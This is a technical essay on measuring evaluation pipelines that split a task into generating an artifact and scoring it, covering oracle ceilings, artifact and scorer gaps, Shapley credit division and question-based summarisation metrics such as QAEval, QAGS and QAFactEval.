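Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, examined each component of a system that captions photographs. The first listed words for what it detected in the image, the second wrote 500 candidate captions from those words without seeing the image, and a reranker chose one. Crowdworkers corrected each component's output for 1,000 images and rated the resulting captions. Without corrections, 57.8% of the captions were satisfactory. Correcting the word lists raised this to 68.0%, removing clumsy or implausible captions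 to 59.3%, choosing among the top ten captions by hand to 73.6%, and all three together to 86.9%. The designers had expected the word detector to matter more than the reranker.

### Five conditions

A full study of a two-step evaluation needs five conditions. One is direct scoring, and the other four pair the generated or the oracle artifact with the actual scorer or an ideal one. In practice, the ideal scorer is a careful person who sees exactly what the actual scorer sees. For example, in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric*, Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020) had people answer a metric's generated questions in place of the usual question-answering model.

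In the earlier example, 80% of the artifacts were good, and the scorer's accuracy was 0.95 with those and 0.50 with the rest. Suppose an ideal scorer is always right with a good artifact and right 60% of the time with a bad one, because some bad artifacts contain useful clues. Its accuracy on the generated artifacts is then $0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.60 = 0.92$.

| | Generated artifact | Oracle artifact |
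|---|---|---|
| Actual scorer | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Ideal scorer | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The realized performance is 0.86. Giving the same scorer ideal artifacts raises accuracy to 0.95, the oracle-artifact ceiling. The difference of 0.09 is the artifact gap. The remaining 0.05, the scorer's error rate on ideal artifacts, is the scorer gap.

Direct scoring had an accuracy of 0.85. Comparing it only with the ceiling makes the pipeline seem ten points more accurate, but its users would gain only one point.

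In real studies, even an ideal scorer with an ideal artifact usually scores below 1.00. The artifact's format may leave out something that matters to the label, or the label itself may be debatable. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that LLM judges levelled off at about 85% accuracy even with human-written rubrics, and attributed the shortfall partly to judging errors and partly to ambiguous preferences. Without an ideal scorer for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the remaining 15% comes from judging errors.

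### Dividing the credit

The artifact gap and scorer gap are calculated by fixing the artifact first. If the evaluators fix the scorer first, accuracy rises by 0.06, from 0.86 to 0.92, and fixing the artifact then adds 0.08. Fixing the artifact adds less in this order because a bad artifact lowers the ideal scorer's accuracy by 0.40, compared with 0.45 for the actual scorer.

Neither order is more correct than the other. A common solution is to average over them, using a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes it as the unique fair division rule, meaning that no other rule satisfies a particular set of fairness conditions. If $v$ is the accuracy with the given steps fixed, the artifact's share is

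$$\phi_{\text{artifact}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{artifact}) - v(\text{none})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{scorer})\big]$$

This gives $(0.09 + 0.08)/2 = 0.085$ for the artifact and $(0.06 + 0.05)/2 = 0.055$ for the scorer, which add up to the full shortfall of 0.14.

*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applied the same rule to the modules of LLM agents by swapping default modules for test versions in every possible combination. The number of combinations doubles with each module, so a two-step pipeline needs four and the captioning system would need eight. Nushi and colleagues' overall comparison included only five of the eight. Their single fixes gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, or 27.5 in total, and the combined fix gained 29.1, so the interactions between components were either small or cancelled each other out.

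Because the Shapley split averages, it can credit a step with a gain that fixing that step alone would not produce. Suppose accuracy is 0.70 and stays there if either step alone becomes ideal, but reaches 1.00 if both do. The split gives each step 0.15. A team that can work on only one step should look at the gain from fixing that step alone, which in the main example is 0.09 for the artifact and 0.06 for the scorer.

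There may be no sensible way to divide the blame for a single wrong output. One of the captions was "A blender sitting on top of a cake", for a photograph without a blender, and any of the system's three components could have prevented the mistake. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) reports that the word detector listed "blender" with fairly low confidence, the language model wrote an implausible sentence around it and ranked that sentence 108th of 500, and the reranker chose it anyway.

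### How the oracle was made

Researchers use "oracle" for artifacts produced in very different ways. The most important difference is how much the person or procedure that produced the artifact knew about the right verdict.

A blind expert writes the artifact without seeing the label. The annotators for RubricBench, for example, wrote their rubrics from the instruction, without seeing the answers that a judge would later compare. If accuracy rises with such an artifact, the scorer can use a better artifact than it has been getting. That accuracy is also a lower bound on what the scorer can achieve, since the expert did not know the label.

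Even a blind expert can produce a biased artifact if they start from a model's draft. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) found that when people annotate grammar by correcting a program's output, their annotations are biased towards that output, and automatic tools score better against them than against annotations made from scratch. Min and colleagues' annotators similarly revised a model's list of atomic facts. If a revised list keeps some of the model's omissions, the artifact gap will look smaller than it is.

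A hindsight oracle is an artifact that researchers select because it led to the right verdict. *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition* (2020) combined four systems that find names in text, using an oracle that picks whichever system is correct. F1 rose by about 4 points on one dataset and 6 on another. This shows that the systems make different mistakes, but not that the correct one can be chosen without the labels.

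Selecting artifacts after seeing the verdicts can also make lucky guesses look like skill. A scorer that flips a coin is right half the time. If it judges each item with five different artifacts, and the researchers keep one that led to the right verdict whenever there is one, its measured accuracy would be about $1 - 0.5^5$, or 97%.

*Support Vector Rubrics* shows how much choosing rubrics in hindsight can raise accuracy. Its method learns from preference data which criteria separate good answers from bad ones, and selects six criteria for each prompt. On RubricBench's 1,147 pairs of answers, the same judge was right 82.8% of the time with the learned rubrics and 83.1% with the human ones. But on about 13% of the pairs it was right only with the learned rubrics, on about another 13% it was right only with the human ones, and on just 3.7% it was wrong with both. Picking whichever rubric turned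 out to be right for each pair would therefore give an "oracle" accuracy of 96.3%, with the same judge and no new rubrics.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran a similar test on passages that four models used to answer factual questions. With passages chosen by human annotators, the models answered 67 to 74% of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset correctly. When the researchers kept only the human-chosen passages that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, accuracy rose to between 74 and 79%. This gain of five to seven points came entirely from removing passages after seeing which ones had helped, since the passages themselves did not change.

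Other oracle artifacts already contain the verdict. A list of claims might include a human label of "supported" or "unsupported" for each claim, and a highlighted error might be marked with its severity. The scorer then only has to count the labels or apply a penalty. Its agreement with people's overall ratings shows whether the counting rule is sensible, but not whether the scorer could have checked the claims itself. Researchers can test whether the scorer is copying the verdict by reversing the labels in the artifact and seeing if the scores reverse too.

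### Giving the scorer the source

Some studies report another kind of ceiling, in which the scorer reads all the material it normally can't see. In a debate, for example, the judge reads the whole text instead of only quotations from it. Full access gives the scorer more information and either leaves the artifact unchanged or removes it.

Suppose accuracy rises from 0.86 to 0.97 when the scorer has full access to the source. The difference of 0.11 is the accuracy lost by hiding the source from the scorer. It is not an artifact gap, because even the best selection of quotations might recover only part of it. 0.97 also may not be the maximum, since a scorer that handles long documents poorly might do better with a few well-chosen quotations.

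The division of credit between the artifact and the scorer also depends on what the ideal scorer can access. In the table, it had access only to what the actual scorer had. With access to everything, it would be right every time, even with a bad artifact, and the 0.92 would become 1.00. The artifact's Shapley share would then fall from 0.085 to 0.045, and the scorer's would rise from 0.055 to 0.095. The generator would look much less important, although neither it nor the actual scorer had changed.

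### Why the ceiling can be too low

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe their human-rubric condition as "an upper bound for rubric-guided evaluation". But on the benchmark's chat prompts, the learned rubrics in *Support Vector Rubrics* reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 80.6% for the human rubrics. That margin is small enough to be chance. The larger problem is that the accuracy with an expert's artifact comes from one artifact and one scorer, so it is an upper bound only if no other artifact would make that scorer more accurate.

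A scorer may work better with text by another model than with text by an expert. Deutsch and colleagues compared expert-written and generated questions in their question-based metric and found almost no difference in agreement on single summaries. But for ranking systems, the generated questions gave a Spearman correlation at least 0.05 higher once the sample included about six sets of documents. The generated questions were wordier, often repeating most of a sentence from the reference summary. The researchers' best guess is that the extra words gave the question-answering model more keywords to match, though they found no clear pattern in the data.

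Experts may also choose content that isn't the best for a particular scorer. When Zhang, Bi and colleagues selected helpful passages for each model from a larger pool of search results and human choices, accuracy on Natural Questions reached 79 to 82%. Passages selected for one model helped the others less than the human choices did. That could happen if the selected passages had helped only by luck, but two findings suggest a real difference between models. Models did better with passages selected for a model in their own family than with passages selected for one in another family, and the human-chosen passages that helped a model tended to be more predictable to it.

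An ideal artifact can even make a score less accurate by removing an error that offset another. Suppose an answer has ten claims, eight of them true, and a strict scorer rejects every false claim and a fifth of the true ones. With the complete list, the expected score is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. If the generator leaves out one of the false claims, the expected score is $(8 \times 0.8)/9 = 0.71$, which is closer to the true 0.80. Replacing the generator's list with an expert's complete list would therefore increase the error from 0.09 to 0.16. If the scorer were equally strict with every system and the generator made the same omissions for each, the ranking might not be affected, but comparisons with a fixed pass mark would be less reliable.

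Nushi and colleagues found the same effect in captions. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a bear with glasses and generated a caption about a person instead. Across all the images, correcting the detected activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%.

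The artifact gap can also mislead in the other direction, when the second step has learned to rely on correct input. *A POS Tier Is the Key to Automated Annotation* (2026) studied a model that uses part-of-speech tags to help write word-by-word glosses for Irabu, a Ryukyuan language of southern Japan. The model had trained only on correct tags. A tagger then tagged 405 test words, 91.6% of them correctly. Glossing accuracy did not fall on the correctly tagged words. On the other 34, switching from human to predicted tags turned 44.1% of the glosses from right to wrong, and the results were worse than those of a model without any tags. Overall accuracy fell by 4 points, which wiped out the benefit of using tags. This kind of artifact gap is partly due to the second step, and training that step on imperfect tags might reduce the gap without a better tagger.

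### The information limit

There is a true upper bound, but it comes from the material that the generator reads. Let $Y$ be the correct verdict, $x$ the original material and $z$ an artifact that the generator computes from $x$. Write $I(Y;x)$ for the mutual information between $Y$ and $x$, which measures how much knowing $x$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. According to a basic result of information theory, the data processing inequality,

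$$I(Y;x) \geq I(Y;z)$$

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use this to compare one model that reads everything with several models that pass messages, and they give a short proof in terms of errors. Suppose some rule reads only $z$ and is right 90% of the time. A reader of $x$ can write $z$ in the same way as the generator did, apply the same rule, and also be right 90% of the time. The lowest achievable error rate from $x$, written $P_e(x)$, therefore can't be higher than the one from $z$. The same argument shows that having both is no better than having $x$ alone:

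$$P_e(x, z) = P_e(x) \leq P_e(z)$$

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result about comparing sources of evidence, which he called experiments. If someone can produce $z$ from $x$, possibly with added noise, then a reader of $x$ can do at least as well as a reader of $z$ at every decision, however different mistakes are weighted. The converse also holds. Because the result holds for any weighting, the limit still applies if evaluators switch from accuracy to a measure that, say, weights missed errors ten times as heavily as false alarms.

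These results assume a reader who makes perfect use of $x$, which no scorer does. An encrypted message contains the same information as the original, but most readers can use it only after it is decrypted. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses this example to argue that computation can "create usable information", and defines a measure of information that depends on the reader's abilities and for which the data processing inequality fails. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't contradict the original inequality, since processing adds no information and only makes existing information easier to use. A list of claims can help a scorer in this way.

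How much a limited reader gains depends on how limited it is. Tran and Kiela gave single models and multi-model pipelines the same budget of thinking tokens on multi-step reasoning questions. The single models matched the best pipeline, within the margin of error, at every budget except the smallest. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) reports that the order reversed in favor of the pipelines when Tran and Kiela heavily corrupted the input.

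Anchan and Sen modelled the trade-off. Splitting a task keeps each model's input short, but information may be lost whenever one model summarises its work for the next. They measured the losses from long inputs and from summaries on a ledger-reconciliation task, and predicted that splitting would help for ledgers of more than 10 transactions. It did at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within 9 percentage points of those predicted. They did not test shorter ledgers and used only one model. If evaluation follows the same pattern, artifacts should help most with long outputs and long sources. This would fit the finding in *MiniCheck* that splitting short claims made almost no difference to GPT-4.

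The inequality also stops applying when the generator has information that is not in $x$. *PACE* (2026) lists external tools as one way a group of models can get around it. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026) illustrates this with a scheduling task. A critic may reread the same records and notice that a schedule exceeds capacity, while a specialist may look up a service provider missing from the records. Both can improve the schedule, but only the specialist adds new information.

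Human experts also bring outside knowledge. When a physician writes a checklist for a medical answer, the checklist contains medicine that the generator may never have learned. The artifact gap then reflects both how well the generator turns what it knows into an artifact and how much it doesn't know. Better prompting can fix only the first. To separate the two, researchers could give the generator the same reference works as the expert.

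If the same model generates and scores, reads the same material in both roles, and has no tools, the artifact contains no outside knowledge. Any gain comes from extra computation or from presenting the material in a more usable form. A fair direct-scoring baseline therefore gets the same number of thinking tokens as the whole pipeline.

### What authors should report

Authors who use an oracle artifact should report at least the following, all on the same items:

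- the accuracy of direct scoring, with a similar amount of computation
- the realized performance, with the artifacts that the generator writes in normal use
- the oracle-artifact ceiling, with the same scorer and prompt
- who or what produced the oracle artifact, from which material, whether a model wrote the first draft, and whether anyone saw the label or the scorer's verdicts
- what the scorer could read in each condition
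- how many items each condition got right that the other got wrong

The first three figures are enough to state the artifact gap. Claiming that the generator is the main bottleneck also requires an ideal scorer, at least on a sample. This is expensive but feasible. Nushi and colleagues paid $1,850 to correct and rate the output of all three components for 1,000 images.

In the comparison of learned and human rubrics, the human rubrics were ahead by only 3 pairs out of 1,147, and the two sets gave different results on 307. The 0.3-point gap therefore has a margin of error of about ±3 points, so either set could be better for that judge.

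## Questions as the artifact: metrics that ask and answer

Question-based metrics for summaries are a useful test of the ideas so far because researchers have tried using people instead of models for nearly every step. The best-known metrics date from 2019 to 2021, and some work since 2025 has rebuilt the design with LLMs.

### From a summary to a score

Suppose a model summarises the rugby report as "Kevin Sinfield scored his first try of the season against Castleford", when the real scorer was Joel Moon. A typical metric processes the sentence as follows:

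1. A program picks out phrases to ask about, usually names and noun phrases, such as "Kevin Sinfield" and "Castleford".
2. A model writes a question that each phrase answers, such as "Who scored his first try of the season against Castleford?"
3. A second model answers each question from the summary, and the pipeline drops the question if the answer isn't the original phrase.
4. The second model answers the remaining questions from the report, or marks them as unanswerable.
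5. A comparison step scores the similarity of each new answer to the original phrase from 0 to 1. "Joel Moon" and "Kevin Sinfield" get 0.
6. The metric averages the similarities.

If $P$ is the set of phrases that survive the filter, $q_a$ the question for phrase $a$, and $A(q_a, D)$ the answer from the source document $D$, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{a \in P} \mathrm{sim}\big(A(q_a, D),\, a\big)$$

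The artifact is the list of questions with their expected answers, so steps 1 to 3 make up the generator and steps 4 to 6 the scorer. The scorer can compare answers by exact match or by F1 over shared words, which gives partial credit. Both methods give a score of zero to a paraphrase that shares no words with the expected answer. LERC, a model trained on 40,000 human ratings of answer pairs, can give such a paraphrase credit.

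What the metric measures depends on which text supplies the questions. It measures faithfulness (whether the source supports what the summary states) when the questions come from the summary under test and are answered from the source. It measures content (whether the summary includes what matters) when the questions come from the source or a human-written reference summary and are answered from the summary under test.

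### Metrics of content

*Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization* (Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad, 2019) introduced APES, which scores a summary with fill-in-the-blank questions. A program removes one name at a time from a reference summary, and a model tries to fill the gap after reading the summary under test. The score is the share of gaps the model fills correctly.

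Running APES on the reference summaries tests the scorer. These summaries contain all the answers, so they would score 100% with a perfect reading model, but they scored 85.5%. A leading summariser of the time scored 38.2%, so most of its shortfall came from its summaries, though the reading model's errors limit every score.

APES also needs summaries with plenty of names. Eyal and colleagues tested it on data from the 2011 Text Analysis Conference (TAC), where summaries averaged only 0.87 names, so they used just the topic "Investigations and Trials", which averaged 3.35. They compared APES with human scores from the Pyramid method, in which annotators mark the content a summary shares with several reference summaries. APES had a Pearson correlation of 0.61 with the Pyramid scores, slightly higher than the 0.59 for ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. That comparison pooled all the summaries.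 When Deutsch and colleagues instead calculated the correlation separately for each input and averaged the results, APES still had 0.61 but ROUGE-1 had 0.73.

Deutsch and colleagues' own metric, QAEval, asks about noun phrases as well as names. To see how much this adds, one of them wrote 801 questions for 20 reference summaries and matched each to the Pyramid's content units. Questions about names covered 57% of the units, and questions about noun phrases covered 91%.

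The previous section's finding that generated questions did at least as well as expert-written ones comes from this study, which covered 58 summarisers on ten inputs. Both sets of questions asked about the same phrases, so the result shows only that an expert's wording didn't help. Experts might have done better if they had also chosen what to ask about.

Deutsch and colleagues then kept the generated questions and replaced the scorer. One of them answered about 2,900 questions by hand and judged whether answers were correct. The table shows item-level correlations with human ratings on the TAC 2008 data.

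| Who answers | Who compares answers | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| model | word-overlap F1 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| person | word-overlap F1 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| model | person | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| person | person | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| *Pyramid method* | | 0.63 | 0.69 |

With people doing both jobs, generated questions came close to the Pyramid method, so the scorer seems to have been the main weakness.

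The two replacements improve the Pearson correlation almost independently, adding 0.12 and 0.13 alone and 0.27 together. For the Spearman correlation, they interact. Human answering adds only 0.05 when word overlap is used to check the answers, but 0.17 when a person checks them, probably because word overlap rejects many correct answers. For a question about political pressure on Syria, the expected answer was "The February assassination", and the answering model returned "The killing of Lebanon's former PM Rafiq Hariri". Word overlap gives this correct answer almost no credit. Across the TAC sample, when the model correctly classified a question as answerable, its answers had an average F1 of 47%, but a person judged 84% of them correct.

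The Shapley split from the previous section divides the Pearson gain almost equally, with 0.13 for answering and 0.14 for comparing. It divides the Spearman gain into 0.11 for answering and 0.23 for comparing, which makes comparing look about twice as important.

That difference may be noise. The TAC test used four systems on ten inputs, and no difference between the correlations was statistically significant. Without ties, swapping two adjacent systems in the ranking for one input changes the average Spearman correlation by at least 0.02, so six swaps could produce the whole interaction.

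The pattern also disappeared on CNN/DailyMail, a dataset of news articles with short highlights as summaries. The four Spearman correlations, in the table's order, were 0.23, 0.14, 0.24 and 0.21, with 16 systems and ten inputs. Deutsch and colleagues point out that the answering model was better on this dataset. Its F1 at recognising answerable questions was 75%, compared with 52% on TAC and 92% on the kind of data it had trained on. This could explain why human answering didn't help, but not why the correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.14.

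Deutsch and Roth (2022) tested the comparison step alone in a larger follow-up, *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, labelling 200 answer pairs for each combination of metric and dataset. For QAEval on CNN/DailyMail, LERC judged 88% of the pairs correctly and F1 79.5%, but using LERC raised the item-level Kendall's $\tau$ only from 0.22 to 0.24. Skipping the comparison and counting every question the model classified as answerable as correct gave 0.26. On TAC 2008, exact match was the least accurate checker, at 64.5%, but had the highest system-level $\tau$, 0.74 compared with 0.68 for F1 and LERC. A more accurate step therefore doesn't guarantee a better metric. The TAC result is still consistent with the grid, because LERC was only one point more accurate than F1 there, a much smaller improvement than a human checker provides.

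### Why the averages were better than the parts

On the full TAC 2008 data, QAEval with exact match had a system-level $\tau$ of 0.76, ahead of the Pyramid method at 0.70 and the next-best automatic metric at 0.67. On single summaries, its Pearson correlation was only 0.33, compared with 0.59 for the Pyramid method and 0.50 for the best automatic metric. Using F1 instead of exact match raised the single-summary correlation to 0.46 but lowered the system-level $\tau$ to 0.71.

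Deutsch and colleagues attribute the contrast to the number of questions. QAEval uses about 110 questions for one summary but more than 5,000 for a system's average over 48 inputs. If errors are independent between inputs, averaging 48 summaries cuts the noise by a factor of about seven. Two other results fit this explanation. Using four reference summaries instead of one, which also supplies more questions, raised QAEval's item-level Pearson correlation by 0.15 and ROUGE's by 0.08. The correlation for QAGS, a faithfulness metric by Wang and colleagues, rose from 0.41 with ten questions per summary to 0.55 with twenty and 0.58 with fifty.

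Averaging helps only if the errors don't favour particular systems. That was plausible on TAC, where all the summarisers copied sentences from the source, so word matching was unlikely to penalise one more than another. A system that paraphrased heavily could score too low, and averaging over more questions would not correct this.

Averaging also cannot explain why QAEval beat the Pyramid method, which averaged over the same inputs. Deutsch and colleagues suggest that QAEval's questions cover more content, since 21% of them were about something outside the Pyramid's units.

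### Metrics of faithfulness

Wang and colleagues' QAGS takes up to ten phrases from a summary, generates 100 candidate questions and keeps the 20 most probable after filtering. On CNN/DailyMail, its item-level Pearson correlation with human judgments was 0.55, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap metric. On XSum, where each summary is one sentence that heavily paraphrases a BBC article, the correlation was only 0.17, compared with 0.13.

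Durmus, He and Diab (2020) published a similar metric, FEQA, a month later. It had correlations of 0.32 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.26 on XSum, where none of the word-overlap metrics had a significant correlation. On another set of CNN/DailyMail summaries, however, Deutsch and Roth measured 0.20 for FEQA, lower than the 0.25 for ROUGE-2 and the 0.34 for FactCC, a classifier trained to detect inconsistencies.

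Wang and colleagues manually checked 400 questions generated from XSum summaries. They found that 8.75% were nonsense, and the model answered 32.5% incorrectly from the article. For another 8%, the answers from the article and the summary were both correct but shared too few words for F1 to match them. A further 8.25% made sense but had no answer in the article, usually because the generator had copied an invented fact from the summary. Durmus and colleagues manually checked 100 questions. About 94 were mostly grammatical and suited to their answer phrases, and the answering model behaved correctly on 78.

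Answering from the article was the most error-prone step in QAGS, but a better answering model didn't improve the metric. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest raised F1 on a standard question-answering test from 76% to 84% but lowered the CNN/DailyMail correlation from 0.55 to 0.51. The test questions were about Wikipedia, so the stronger model may not have been better at answering questions about news. A worse question generator lowered the CNN/DailyMail correlation from 0.55 to 0.48, but there was no clear trend on XSum.

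*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) combines faithfulness and content coverage in one metric. Questions generated from the summary give a precision score, questions generated from the source give a recall score, and the final score is their harmonic mean. A classifier weights the source questions by how likely a human summary is to answer them.

| QuestEval version | Consistency | Relevance | Average of four qualities |
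|---|---|---|---|
| precision only | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| recall only | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| both | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

These are item-level Pearson correlations with expert ratings. Combining the two parts gave the best average but made the metric worse at judging consistency, which supports Durmus and colleagues' view that faithfulness and content need separate scores. The recall score checks only whether the summary answers a question, not whether the answer is correct, because matching words would reject "ACL" when the source gives the full name. A summary that wrongly names Sinfield as the try scorer would therefore still get credit for covering who scored.

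In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried to find the best model for each step. They tested combinations on SummaC, a benchmark of six datasets labelled for consistency, and then changed one component of the best combination at a time. They scored each combination by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Change to the best combination | Balanced accuracy |
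|---|---|
| none | 77.5% |
| ask only about names | 66.4% |
| use the weakest question generator | 67.0% |
| remove the filter and the zero score for unanswerable questions | 67.4% |
| compare answers by exact match | 68.4% |
| use the weakest answering model | 75.7% |

Fabbri and colleagues conclude that answering ability is not the bottleneck. But in every run, one model, ELECTRA-large, decided which questions were answerable, and the other models only answered those questions. When the researchers stopped scoring unanswerable questions as zero, accuracy fell to 72.1%. Recognising that a text contains no answer is part of answering ability, and it mattered here as it did in QAEval.

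The best question generator mostly copied the summary's wording and wrote the longest questions, averaging about 17 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with about 10 for the others. Generators that wrote more fluent questions did worse. Extra detail in a question makes the right answer easier to find, but a question that copies more of the summary is also more likely to copy its mistakes.

### A good score for the wrong reasons

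Question-based metrics score each phrase separately, so many researchers assumed they could also locate errors. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) tested this on summaries in which people had marked which words were wrong. It compared QAFactEval and the faithfulness half of QuestEval with DAE, a model that checks whether the source supports each grammatical relation in the summary, and with an exact-match rule that flags a phrase if any of its main words is missing from the source.

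For whole summaries, the question-based metrics beat both methods on one dataset, roughly matched them on another and did worse on a third. For individual phrases, the exact-match rule beat the question-based metrics on all three datasets. The table gives the F1 for finding wrong phrases, counting only phrases that both question-based metrics had scored. This restriction favours those metrics, because it leaves out the phrases that QAFactEval's filter drops, about 30% of the total.

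| Method | GD21 (XSum) | CLIFF (CNN/DailyMail) | CLIFF (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact match | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| DAE | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

Exact match detects some kinds of error better than others. It works well when a summariser invents a detail, but it would miss the error in the rugby summary because the full report mentions Kevin Sinfield's retirement.

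Kamoi and colleagues attribute much of the poor performance to errors that the questions inherit from the summary. To check the phrase "Castleford", for example, a model might generate the question "Against whom did Kevin Sinfield score his first try of the season?" Sinfield didn't score, so a careful reader of the report should call the question unanswerable. The metric then marks "Castleford" as an error, although that part of the summary is correct.

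For CLIFF's XSum summaries that contained an error, about 48% of QuestEval's questions and 99% of QAFactEval's copied at least one wrong word from the summary. On CNN/DailyMail, the figures were 26% and 45%. An XSum summary is only one sentence long, so a long question repeats nearly all of it.

This explains how a metric can score whole summaries accurately while misjudging individual phrases. A question can inherit an error only from a summary that contains one, so wrongly marking "Castleford" lowers the score of a summary that already deserves a low score.

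The measured harm varied by dataset, however. On CNN/DailyMail, QAFactEval accepted 93% of correct phrases when the question had no inherited errors and 65% when it had copied an invented detail. On CLIFF's XSum summaries, the figures were nearly equal, at 65% and 64%. On GD21 they were 29% and 8%, so the metric rejected most correct phrases even when the question had no inherited errors. The comparison is also confounded, because the questions without inherited errors include all those from error-free summaries, which may be easier to check. Inherited errors are clearly common, but they don't fully explain why the metric rejects correct phrases.

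### Short questions, long questions and human questions

Shorter questions copy fewer mistakes from the summary but can become ambiguous. In one of Kamoi and colleagues' examples, a summary correctly mentions heavy rain in Cambridgeshire. "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in the summary, but the article also reports rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire. If a model correctly answers with those counties, the metric still marks "Cambridgeshire" as wrong. The best question length depends on the source and on which parts of the summary are wrong, and the question generator doesn't have that information.

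To test whether people could write better questions, Kamoi and colleagues wrote 2,186 of them for 793 phrases in 150 summaries. For each phrase they wrote the shortest clear question, the longest reasonable one and, where possible, some in between. For "a new hospital", in a summary about plans for a hospital in Somerset, the shortest question was "What does the plan propose to build?", while the longest also mentioned the £3m boost from the government. They then gave the questions to QAFactEval's answering and comparison models. At all three lengths, the questions were no better at locating errors than QAFactEval's own questions.

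Performance improved significantly when the researchers used the labels to choose a question for each phrase, taking the highest-scoring question if the phrase was correct and the lowest-scoring one if it was wrong. They conclude that most phrases have a question of the right length, but that no rule can find it in advance.

The first half of that conclusion is doubtful because the oracle chooses questions in hindsight, which can reward luck. Kamoi and colleagues had about 2.8 questions per phrase. With three questions per phrase and purely random scores, choosing this way would make a correct phrase outscore a wrong one 95% of the time instead of half the time. Questions about the same phrase tend to get similar scores, so the real effect of luck would be smaller, but the improvement alone doesn't show that some questions were better.

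### Whether stronger models could repair the design

Kamoi and colleagues conclude that the framework has fundamental problems that stronger models alone cannot fix. Part of their argument doesn't depend on any experiment. If the generator copies an error into a question, the question rests on a false premise. Even a perfect model should call that question unanswerable, and under the pipeline's current rules, a correct phrase is then marked as wrong.

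The experimental support is narrower because the experiment varied only who wrote the questions, and the human questions weren't fully independent of the generated ones. The writers could see QAFactEval's question for each phrase and often built their longest version on it. Kamoi and colleagues considered having people answer the questions too, but rejected the idea because people can't sensibly answer questions that contain invented facts. They also cited QAFactEval's finding that the choice of answering model matters little, but that finding concerned whole summaries, and one model decided which questions were answerable. It therefore remains unclear how much a better answering step would help locate errors.

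Letting the answering model correct a question's false premise might also help. If it could reply that Moon scored the try, not Sinfield, the pipeline could accept "Castleford" and reject "Kevin Sinfield". The models in these metrics could only return a phrase or no answer, but a current LLM can make such corrections. Such a pipeline would be close to asking the LLM to mark the wrong words.

Better components improved the scoring of whole summaries. On SummaC's test data, QAFactEval reached 77.8% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for QuestEval. Kamoi and colleagues argue that long questions succeed because they work much like entailment models, since a question that repeats all but one phrase of a sentence checks nearly the whole sentence. They therefore recommend using entailment models instead. But QAFactEval also beat the best entailment metric, which reached 75.7%. Combining QAFactEval with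 entailment scores and tuning the result on human labels raised accuracy to 79.5%, the only statistically significant improvement over earlier metrics. Questions may therefore add something to entailment when scoring whole summaries, even though question-based metrics are poor at locating errors.

### The return of questions in 2025 and 2026

Most checks of long answers now split the text into claims and verify each one without using questions. Questions are now mainly one option among several. *QFS-Composer* (2026), on summarisation for less-resourced languages, still describes QAGS and QuestEval as evaluation frameworks, while other projects have replaced the old components with LLMs.

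*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry et al., 2025) compares three ways of finding what an answer leaves out, given a set of source texts. The first splits the answer and the sources into claims and checks which claims entail which. The second generates questions, answers them from each text and compares those answers. The third gives an LLM the answer and all the sources at once and asks it to list the covered and missing facts. All three score the answer by the share of relevant facts it covers.

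The question-based method needs fewer comparisons than the claim-based one because it compares only answers to the same question. With 20 claims in the answer and 100 in the sources, the claim-based method needs 13,900 comparisons. The question-based method also lets the answering model see a whole text, whereas the claim-based method compares claims without their context. Dejl and colleagues still found the single LLM call surprisingly effective compared with these two longer pipelines, though less robust and less detailed. The single call is close to direct scoring, so its effectiveness suggests that earlier pipelines used many of their steps to compensate for models that couldn't do the whole task.

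Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongSumEval*, make a stronger case for questions. An LLM writes 6 to 12 questions about a document and 4 to 10 about its summary, including "how" and "why" questions that earlier metrics rarely asked. Coverage is the share of the document's questions that can be answered from the summary, and consistency depends on whether the two texts give similar answers to the summary's questions. Over seven datasets, the highest Kendall's $\tau$ with human ratings was 0.68 for consistency and 0.74 for coverage on long documents. The comparison metrics were QuestEval, QAEval and SummaQA, an older content metric. Beating them shows that LLMs improved the components, but not that using questions is better than asking the same LLM for a score.

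Some weaknesses of earlier metrics remain. A wrong answer still counts as coverage, as in QuestEval. The longest documents have about 27,000 words, so twelve questions is only one per 2,250 words, whereas QAGS was still improving at fifty questions for a short news summary. Ranking the questions by importance helps only if the LLM correctly identifies what is important.

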